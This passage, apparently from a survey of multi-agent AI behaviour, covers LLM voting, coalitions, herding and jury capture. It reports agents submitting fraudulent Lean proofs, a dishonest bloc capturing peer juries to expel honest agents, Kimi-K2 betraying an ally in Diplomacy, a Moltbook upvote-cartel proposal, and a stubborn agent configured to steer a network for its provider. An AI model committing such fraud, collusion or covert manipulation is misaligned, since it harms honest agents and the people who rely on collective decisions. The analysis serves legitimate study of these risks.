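An insincere ballot may also be a mistake. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B with 180 students in Zurich who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 proposed city projects. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. It used 180 LLM voters for each condition and four types of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, dividing ten points among projects, and ranking five.

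A voter with stable preferences should produce similar rankings of the projects with all four ballot types. Kendall's τ measures this similarity. It is 1 when two rankings order every pair of projects the same way, −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between ballot types was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 also often gave out more than its ten points.

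The order and numbering of the projects also affected the votes. When the researchers reversed the list, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a weak negative correlation with its old one (τ = −0.2). GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list, so shuffling might not reveal an obvious pattern. Individual agents gave convincing reasons for their votes in every version, and the shift was visible only in the totals.

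Adding personas to the prompt, short descriptions of each voter based on the students' survey answers, brought GPT-4's collective ranking closer to the students', raising τ from 0.39 to 0.54. But GPT-4 then voted for projects in the persona's own district and favourite category more often than the students did. Someone reading those ballots might mistake them for calculated self-interest, when the model was relying too heavily on a few facts in its prompt.

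Later work suggests that simple ballots are safer. *Generative AI voting* (2026) emulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that LLM choices were much less consistent on complex preference ballots than in simple majority votes. In a simulated Chicago referendum with 77 LLM voters, in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), ranking five policies and approving five gave similar results, but unlimited approval selected several policies that neither other method had. Chance also affects LLM answers, in addition to the sensitivity to prompts described earlier. *FlockVote* (2025) cites evidence that LLM agents' answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

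On a single ballot, these errors can look the same as strategy. GPT-4 typically approved only five of the 24 projects when it could approve any number, while some students approved all of them. The A supporter in the five-agent example also approves few options, but does so to manipulate the vote. GPT-4 had no information about other ballots, so it had nothing to base a strategy on. Peer review is ambiguous in a similar way. *Agents-as-Peers* found that scores changed when agents rated their own work or could see who had written an answer, and an agent that overrates itself might be biased or might be trying to win.

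Changing either the other ballots or the order of the options, but not both at once, would distinguish strategic voting from layout bias. A strategic voter should change its ballot when the other ballots change in a way that matters and keep it when only the order changes, while a voter with a layout bias should do the opposite. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do not currently include this check, but could add it by presenting each election twice with the options in a different order.

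## How do agents form coalitions, and can a coalition capture a vote?

A single false ballot changes an election only when the result is close. A bloc, a group of agents that vote or act together by plan, can change results that no member could change alone. Coalition theory is the part of game theory that covers which groups will form and whether an outsider can break them up with a better offer.

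### Three agents and one prize

Suppose agents X, Y and Z decide by majority how to split $90, so any two of them can take all of it. X and Y agree on $45 each. Z then offers X $50 and keeps $40, which is better for both of them. Y, now left out, offers Z $50 and keeps $40. X, now left out, can then offer Y the same deal, and the cycle can go on forever.

Every split of the money has this problem. The core is the set of splits that no group could improve on for all its members by acting alone. A split of the $90 is in the core only if every pair gets at least $90 between them, because a pair with less could take the whole prize and share the difference. The three pairs' totals must therefore add up to at least $270. That sum counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least $135 in total. They have only $90, so the core is empty.

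Coalitions are more stable when cooperation increases the total the agents can share. If all three agents could earn $150 together but a pair could earn only $90, a split of $50 each would be in the core, because every pair would already have $100 and couldn't gain by leaving. An agent may also turn down $50 today if it expects its new partner to drop it tomorrow. As with sellers' price floors, an agreement to share a fixed prize can last if its members expect to lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now.

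### Choosing a group for its members

An agent joining a team may care more about its teammates than about bargaining over a prize. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to by who is in them and ignores how the agents outside them are grouped.

An arrangement of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. It is individually stable if any agent that wants to move would hurt someone in the group it wants to join. It is core-stable if no set of agents could all do better by leaving to form their own group. Suppose a weak agent wants to work with a strong one, but the strong one prefers to work alone. No arrangement is Nash-stable, because if they are apart, the weak agent wants to join, and if they are together, the strong one wants to leave. Keeping them apart is individually stable, since the weak agent's arrival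 would hurt the strong one.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether LLM agents settle into Nash-stable groups, in which no agent wants to move to another group. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each episode, the agents sorted themselves into groups to answer a question that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. One agent could move per round, and an episode counted as unstable if agents still wanted to move after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of choosing groups, 2,400 in total.

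| How agents chose groups | Nash-stable | Correct answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At random** | 28.3% | 58% | – |
| **Best immediate payoff** | 52.1% | 69% | 0.71 |
| **Direct question to the model** | 41.8% | 72% | 0.64 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 58.4% | 75% | 0.74 |
| **Majority of several reasoned answers** | 62.7% | 77% | 0.79 |
| **Coalition prompt** | 73.2% | 81% | 0.86 |

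Consistency is how often an agent gave the same answer when asked to compare the same two groups again. The coalition prompt told the agent to compare the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate each group's performance and coordination costs, and then state a preference. With this prompt, six Claude agents reached stability more often than the mixed group (81.2%), but answered fewer questions correctly (74%).

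These figures measure whether agents wanted to move, which is different from whether moving would have helped them. The researchers tested stability by asking each agent three times about every alternative group and taking the majority answer. The paper also has a formula for the value of a group of k members, which they share equally:

value = average of the group's best score in each skill − 0.15 × k^1.3

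By this formula, the stronger GPT-4 agent gets 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and at most 0.04 in a group of three. The other five agents also do far better alone, so the only Nash-stable arrangement is for all six to work separately. So agents that said they were content in a larger group were not maximising the payoff the paper assigns them. They may have been right to ignore that payoff, since the groups' answers became more accurate as reported stability rose.

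The paper's theorems depend on assumptions that the tested models did not meet. One theorem guarantees that a stable arrangement exists if agents' errors in comparing groups are smaller than half the smallest difference in value between them. Guo and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.04 and measured errors of 0.14 to 0.22, so the guarantee does not apply. The true threshold is even lower, at most 0.0015, because the paper's skill scores for the same GPT-4 agent with two different partners, 0.182 and 0.185, differ by only 0.003.

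A second theorem replaces the guarantee with a minimum probability of stability. With five difficult decisions and ten easy ones, it gives

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

where 0.86 and 0.98 are the agents' consistency on difficult and easy decisions. The 0.90 is the share of consistent episodes that ended in stability, which the researchers took from the experiment itself. The theorem alone supports only 0.38 for that factor, which lowers the minimum to about 0.15. The observed 73.2% is compatible with either figure but hardly tests the theory. The calculation also treats the agents' decisions as independent, which is doubtful for pairs of agents that share a model.

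The framework's largest gap for competing agents is its assumption that agents report their preferences truthfully. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic agent might misreport its preferences to change where others end up. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about forming a team than about alliances between rivals.

### Alliances and betrayal in board games

Diplomacy more closely resembles the three-agent game. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs allies to advance, but only one player can win outright, and the rules don't enforce promises.

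*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any LLM play Diplomacy with full negotiation. In one case study, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906 on the game's calendar, France demanded that Italy withdraw two armies at once. In return, it offered to redirect one of its own armies and discuss a demilitarised zone, and it threatened a full invasion if Italy refused. In spring 1908, France carried out a planned invasion even though Italy had kept all its previous agreements. The paper describes this as opportunistic betrayal of a weaker model.

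This case shows that an LLM agent can use an agreement to keep a neighbour from attacking and then attack it, but not how often this happens. Betrayal is also a normal part of Diplomacy, so a model that breaks promises there may keep them elsewhere. Win rates do not help much in measuring betrayal, since a player can win through loyal alliances or well-timed betrayals. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of LLMs in the game focus on final outcomes and pay little attention to players' messages. It also cites evidence that prompts alone can turn an LLM negotiator from cooperative to adversarial.

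In other games, the coalition is secret. In Among Us, a few players are impostors who know each other, while the others do not know whom to trust. Players can vote to eject a suspect in short meetings, and the impostors win once they match the rest of the crew in number. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reasoning models were often good at deceiving but worse at detecting it, with similar gaps in the games Avalon and Werewolf. If this gap persists in newer models, a hidden bloc would have an advantage in any vote that depends on the other agents recognising it.

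### How two voters can beat three

A bloc can win a vote without deceiving anyone about who its members are. Suppose five agents vote by Borda's rule, with three options, so each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Three agents prefer A, then B, then C. The other two prefer B, then A, then C.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone votes sincerely** | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
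| **One B supporter puts A last** | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| **Both B supporters put A last** | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| **Both sides put their rival last** | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

With ties again broken alphabetically, neither B supporter can gain by misreporting alone, but together they can defeat A, the first choice of three of the five agents. They could not do this under plurality or instant runoff, where A's three first choices are enough to win. They also could not do it under Copeland's rule, because A beats B by three votes to two wherever the B supporters rank C.

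The B supporters need to coordinate, but they don't need to trust each other much. A seller in a cartel earns more by undercutting the others, while each B supporter wants B to win and has no reason to abandon the plan. Blocs of agents with the same goal should therefore be easier to maintain than price agreements. Vote trading is more fragile, because an agent that receives support for its proposal today can refuse to return it tomorrow.

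The majority can respond by putting B last, which restores A's victory. But C, the last choice of all five agents, then finishes only one point behind. If the B supporters overreacted by putting C first, C would win by seven points to six.

### The odds of capturing a jury

Agents that review one another's work may leave each decision to a small jury instead of asking everyone to vote. Suppose a system draws five jurors at random from a large population and decides by simple majority. A bloc that makes up a fraction p of the population controls at least three seats with probability

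10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities of getting exactly three, four and five seats. The table compares these results with those of the same calculation for a jury of 15.

| Bloc's share of the population | Controls a jury of 5 | Controls a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 16% | 5% |
| **40%** | 32% | 21% |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% |
| **60%** | 68% | 79% |

A bloc with 40% of the population would lose every majority vote of the whole population if everyone else opposed it, but it would hold a majority on almost a third of five-member juries. Larger juries reduce this risk while the bloc is a minority and increase it once the bloc is a majority.

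The danger grows if the bloc can bring repeated charges. With a 32% chance of controlling each jury, a bloc that brings ten separate charges against an honest agent has a 98% chance of controlling at least one. If a conviction means expulsion, each one also increases the bloc's share of the remaining population. In a population of 100 with 40 bloc members, expelling 20 honest agents would raise the bloc's share to half.

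Honest agents can use the same juries to expel bloc members, and at the start they control 68% of them. If both sides bring charges equally often and honest jurors never make mistakes, the bloc will usually shrink. But when the bloc has two seats, it needs only one of the three honest jurors to be wrong to win, which happens 27% of the time if each independently errs in one case out of ten.

### Peer juries in a mathematics project

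Google DeepMind tested juries of agents in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper posted on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. Most of the agents ran on two Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

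Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, and invalid work built up in the agents' shared library. When the agents had tools for reviewing and punishing one another, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the tests, without punishing any honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

This protection failed when the dishonest agents coordinated. A bloc of roughly half the agents could take control of the peer juries and have honest agents removed. Such takeovers worked less well against independent juries and juries designated as "police".

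Capture at around 50% is expected when jurors are drawn at random from the population, because a bloc of that size controls half of the juries from the start and can then expel its opponents. A bloc of 30% or 40% would be a more useful test, because it could not win a vote of the whole population but could still capture some juries. EconoTimes does not report results for blocs of other sizes, the number of jurors, or how much better each of the alternative juries did.

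The failure is more serious because software can settle whether a Lean proof is valid. A jury that condemns an honest proof is therefore demonstrably wrong, yet the bloc could still use its juries to expel honest agents. Juries that judge essays, product reviews or business plans would have no such check, so a captured verdict would be much harder to tell from an honest disagreement. The study is stronger evidence of what a dishonest bloc can do once it exists than of whether agents with different owners would form one.

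Agents do not always use their powers to police each other. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents had the means to remove an agent belonging to an organisation that had cheated, but none proposed doing so. Offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them, which could discourage reporting. More certain proof of an offence reduced crime among the other agents but did not change the main offender's behaviour. The experiment used a single model and fairly short runs, and a prompt had steered the main offender towards offending. Results also varied widely between runs with identical rules, so the contrast with DeepMind's study may come from the models or the set-up.

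### A public call for cartels

Online votes are an easier target than juries because a bloc doesn't have to wait for a random draw to give it seats. In a 2026 briefing, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026. On 5 February, a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels" appeared there. The original poster proposed that a group of agents upvote one another's posts and use the resulting karma, the site's reputation score, to launch a digital token. The poster also predicted that five to ten large cartels would dominate "the agent economy" within six months. The thread drew hundreds of comments within days and has apparently since been taken down.

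The post defended the plan with the line "This is not cheating. This is Nash equilibrium for cooperative games." That might be true if giving upvotes had no downside, since no member would gain by withholding them. But if members compete for the highest places on the site, each one does best by collecting upvotes and giving none, and the group needs some way to punish freeloaders. The plan is manipulation in the sense used here whether or not it is an equilibrium. If twenty agents upvote everything the others write, each of their posts gets 19 votes before anyone has judged its quality, and readers may mistake those votes for genuine approval.

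The thread is doubtful evidence that agents decided to collude. A person could have written the post and the replies, or told an agent to write them. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether that happened or whether an agent came up with the plan while pursuing some other goal. Showing that a cartel formed would require evidence of coordinated voting, which hundreds of comments do not provide.

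Who wrote the post may matter less legally. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests that the people in charge of such agents could be held responsible for failing to install safeguards against illegal collusion. This would be new, but the firm thinks it would fit existing case law on competitors that exchange sensitive information. Under that case law, a company that receives such information may have to distance itself publicly to avoid liability. An owner whose agent merely reads a rival's proposal to fix prices could therefore have a reason to make the agent reject it openly.

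## Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Agents can end up on the same side without the plan a bloc needs if each one copies those that chose before it. This is called herding. It differs from correlated behaviour, in which agents act alike because they share a model, a prompt or data, and would do so without seeing one another. Herding can make sense for every agent involved and still lead the group to a bad decision.

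### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how crowd-following happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose buying agents choose one after another between two suppliers, A and B, which at the start are equally likely to be the better one. Each agent runs a private test that points to the better supplier two times in three. It sees which suppliers the earlier agents chose but not their test results, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

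The first agent follows its test and, say, picks A. If the second agent's test also favours A, it picks A too. If its test favours B, the two tests cancel out, so it follows its own and picks B. Each agent's choice therefore shows which option its test favoured.

Suppose the first two agents picked A and the third agent's test favours B. Each test doubles the odds of the supplier it favours, so two tests for A and one for B leave the odds at 2 to 1 for A. The third agent should therefore pick A, as it would if its test had favoured A. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same decision. Every later agent also picks A, which is called an information cascade.

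| First two tests | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 4/9 | Everyone picks the better supplier |
| **Both wrong** | 1/9 | Everyone picks the worse supplier |
| **One right, one wrong** | 4/9 | The tests cancel and the next two agents start afresh |

Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong supplier is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Agents in a cascade do better than a lone agent, which is wrong one time in three, but adding more agents doesn't help. The thousandth agent is still wrong one time in five, because the cascade leaves nearly all of the agents' evidence unused. If 101 agents had each voted according to their own test, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand.

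The cascade is also easy to break. A thousand identical choices reflect the evidence from only two tests, so an agent with three tests of its own in favour of B should pick B. Whether LLM agents would do so depends on how much weight they give to the crowd.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unknown songs in parallel online markets, some of which displayed download counts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for LLM agents. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

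The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Gemma 3 4B. Each model had 17 separate "worlds", and no world mixed models. In one world, 1,440 agents saw song titles without recommendation counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside the titles. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

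Two random halves of a model's population recommended nearly the same songs without counts, but different songs won in different worlds when agents saw counts. Models that don't reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, while reasoning models were on average only a little more unpredictable than people. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the world without counts did, for all 13 models.

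Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far each world's recommendations departed from those that agents made without seeing counts. On average, LLM populations departed about nine times as far as human populations did when songs were in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. These ratios may exaggerate the difference, because the measure (Kullback–Leibler divergence) rises steeply when a song that almost nobody chose independently becomes a hit.

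Human crowds tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones. With songs in random order, the correlation between downloads and independent appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Some LLM populations moved closer to independent appeal and others moved away, and the average change was about zero when popular songs came first. Songs with more independent appeal still tended to do better in every population, so the counts distorted the agents' choices but did not fully determine them.

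Each agent read only four sets of lyrics, and a good song can't recover if no agent opens it. Letting agents read 12 reduced the herding but did not remove it. People also sampled about four songs on average, so the limit alone doesn't explain why people corrected themselves and LLM agents mostly didn't.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this to decline as models improve. But they warn that harder tasks, persuasion or rewards for conforming could increase herding.

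### When an agent gives up its own answer

An agent in a cascade should defer to others when its own evidence is weak. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested this in *Herd Behavior*. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions, showed it a peer's answer and let it answer again. They chose the peer's answer based on how the model had ranked the options. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option the model had considered least likely.

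The model changed its answers much more often on hard questions. When the peer backed its second choice, it changed 58% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only 9% on the easier ARC-Challenge. It switched most often when it was unsure of its own answer and also found the peer's plausible. That pattern is roughly sensible, but accuracy on factual questions fell, so the model deferred too much to its peer.

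The peer's stated education also affected the model's answers. The model changed 51% of them when the prompt described the peer as having a graduate degree and 46% when it described the peer as having a high school diploma. A rival's agent could easily claim a degree.

With several peers, the way their answers were presented affected whether the model switched its own answer. When the model saw totals or percentages, it mostly switched if more peers disagreed with it than agreed. When it saw each peer's answer separately, it tended to keep its answer once three peers agreed with it. Adding reasons produced the most switching overall, and listing the disagreeing peers first also increased it. Whoever compiles the messages therefore has some influence over the decision. Herding was not always harmful, since the combination of settings that caused the most switching also gave the highest group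 accuracy.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed any reason to prefer one option. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's current choice and chose again, with no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same formula:

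P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. Suppose 60% of agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks that option 69% of the time and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the agent picks it only 55% of the time and the lead tends to shrink. A lasting majority requires β above 1, and complete agreement requires a higher β, about 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

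For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limited how many agents could reach full agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study. These models date from 2024 or earlier. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in an interview for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the result shows "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

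Agreement is harder when agents have no existing majority to copy. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked LLM agents to agree on a number by exchanging messages. The honest agents had no preference for any number, yet groups often failed to agree even when all the agents were honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions.

A majority can also hold agents to an option that they would not otherwise favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted nine models' choices on 100 pairs of opinions to

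P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if more than about 72% of agents start with the second opinion, the crowd outweighs the leaning and the group settles with about 94% on that side.

When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they always moved to self-identification from an even split. When 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewables from any starting point. The researchers estimate that groups of Gemini agents could get trapped on about 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups running on ChatGPT on about 30%.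 They call the trapped groups misaligned, but on a contested political question this means only that a group ended up with a position it would not have reached from an even split.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

In both of those studies, every agent saw the whole group, whereas agents on a social network would see only the accounts they follow. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too.

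The researchers also asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of accounts sharing the post. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion is 20% in both cases, so an agent's response to a percentage alone would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

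An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares the post. If its chances of sharing are 10%, 20% and 40% at the first three exposures, the probability that it has shared by the third is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 57%

Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of cascades on networks, which closely predicted how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach half the network. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate, especially on networks where a few accounts had many contacts. They missed, for example, that a post supporting gun ownership could start with 1.6% of agents and reach 73% of a sparse network. An agent that followed three accounts shared this post 82% of the time after one of them did, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

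The success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, all of which the measurements covered. Agents with memories and different instructions would need many more measurements. The method also only predicts how far one post will spread, not which of 48 competing songs will win.

### The member who knows something

In the supplier example, the agents choose wrongly because they see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Letting them talk should solve this, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether it does, called a hidden-profile task. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents should show that the other is better. For instance, all four might know that one candidate has more experience,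 but only one might know that the candidate invented a reference.

A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other Claude models in only 17% to 36%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so for most models discussion spread the misleading evidence better than the decisive facts. Human groups often fail in the same way, either because nobody mentions the unshared fact or because the person who knows it doesn't press it once the others agree. Anthropic's voting figures don't show which of these causes was at work.

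More scepticism would not fix this. In Anthropic's earlier test with a lying scout, agents did badly if they believed too much, but here they do badly if they dismiss a lone dissenter. Hashemi and colleagues cite a similar trade-off in a test of 23 models, where methods for resisting wrong peers generally made the models less receptive to correct ones. Mythos 5 nevertheless did best on both of Anthropic's tasks, which suggests that a model can get better at judging whom to believe, rather than just more or less trusting. The task would be even harder if the agents had rival principals, because the dissenter might have a reason to lie.

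### How a stubborn agent steers a group

An agent that never changes its mind can exploit others that do. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how opinions change in a group. In a simplified form, each agent updates its belief in every round as follows:

new belief = g × first belief + (1 − g) × average of neighbours' beliefs

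The number g measures how firmly an agent holds to its first belief. If one agent never changes its belief and g is 0 for all the others, the whole group eventually adopts that agent's belief, however large the group is. This happens because each round moves the others slightly towards the fixed belief, and they have no tendency to return to their first beliefs.

If the honest agents have some attachment to their first beliefs, the stubborn agent pulls them only part of the way towards its own belief, and how far depends on its position in the network. The second column below gives the stubborn agent's weight in the group's final average belief, calculated from the paper's formulas for six agents, with g = 0.5 for the honest ones and equal attention to every neighbour. The last column gives the share of honest agents in the paper's experiments that started with the right answer and ended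 with a wrong one.

| Stubborn agent's position | Weight in theory | Honest agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre of a star, where all messages pass through it** | 58% | 65% |
| **Any position, with everyone connected** | 31% | 33% |
| **Edge of a star** | 23% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, and 0.5 is an arbitrary choice, so only the shared ranking supports the theory. The experiments tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, in ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions. The stubborn agent's prompt gave it a random wrong answer to defend. It ran on the same model as the other agents, so its success came from persistence and position rather than greater ability. The full model also explained 85% to 98% of the variation in belief changes.

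A company could use this tactic without hacking anything. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) reports Abedini's example of a provider that configures its agent to push a shared network towards a decision that benefits the provider. The agent only has to keep arguing through the normal channels. Groups can protect themselves by adding honest agents or by making them more stubborn, but stubbornness also makes agreement harder.

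*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured how large a committed minority has to be to change an established habit. Agents met in random pairs and each named a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so agents scored better by following the crowd. Once all the agents were using the same letter, the researchers added agents that always named a different one.

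The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48, and it was pushing the group towards a letter the group already tended to prefer. Llama 3.1 70B agents even abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. A tiny minority can therefore tip a group that already leans its way, but it takes far more agents to move a group against its preference. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

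A stubborn minority can sometimes change a group's opinion even if it later leaves. In the 2026 study of opinion pairs, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn of "small numbers of adversarial agents" in their abstract, but the 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the combined group. A planned bloc could supply 35 agents more easily than a lone attacker could.

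### Do AI traders move together?

If many trading agents sold at the same time, they could turn a fall in prices into a crash. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the evidence on this danger is mixed and comes mostly from simulated markets.

In experiments at the US Federal Reserve, LLM agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. This seems to conflict with the Music Lab result, but changing share prices may explain some of the difference. After two traders buy, the share costs more, so a third trader has less reason to copy them, whereas a recommended song costs the same however many agents have chosen it.

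Another study in the survey, *Fin-Bias*, found that models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Agents that read the same report could therefore trade alike without watching one another. They may also share habits. Ouyang and Sui found that their agents made trend-following forecasts and acted on them more consistently than human investors do. Agents like these could all buy into the same price rise, which would be correlated behaviour rather than herding. Saxena and colleagues add that it may be hard to predict whether a bubble will form in a market with LLM agents.

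Economists test whether traders move together using the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, which compares the share of traders buying one stock with the share buying stocks in general, and subtracts the difference that chance would produce. If half of all trades are purchases but 80% of the agents trading one stock are buying it, they are moving together. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. The measure also cannot separate copying from a shared reaction to the same news. Separating them would take something like the Music Lab design, in which agents would receive the same news both with and without being shown other agents' trades.

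Supervisors are not yet well placed to fill the gap. According to the survey, US guidance on model risk from April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others, but supervisors cannot tell from one firm's records whether its agents are moving with everyone else's. Ren and colleagues found no study recording coordination between firms' agents in a live market.

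## Where do the comparisons with markets and elections break down?

Economists and voting theorists developed their theories for people and firms. Economists usually assume that traders decide independently, have something to lose, and each trade under one known identity, and that courts enforce contracts. Voting theorists assume that each voter is a distinct person with their own preferences and one vote. A population of AI agents can violate any of these assumptions, though rarely all of them at once.

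Votes also serve two purposes that depend on different assumptions. Agents with one principal might vote on a medical diagnosis to pool their judgement, which works best if they make different mistakes. Agents can also vote on behalf of people who want different things. This pools preferences, and the most important requirement is that each ballot reflects the right person's wishes.

### How many opinions does a group of agents hold?

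In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is wiser than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

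0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

If 101 voters choose independently between two options and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem requires independent mistakes. If 101 agents always err on the same questions, their majority is right 60% of the time, like any one of them. For cases in between, statisticians calculate an effective number of voters:

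effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the voters always err together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, where the effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average that varies as much as the average of n correlated ones. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about three. A million agents would hardly improve on that, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

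The formula is only a guide for majority votes, because very different patterns of error can have the same correlation. Each group below has 101 agents, and each agent is right 60% of the time overall. In both groups, the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.375, and errors are independent within each type of question.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
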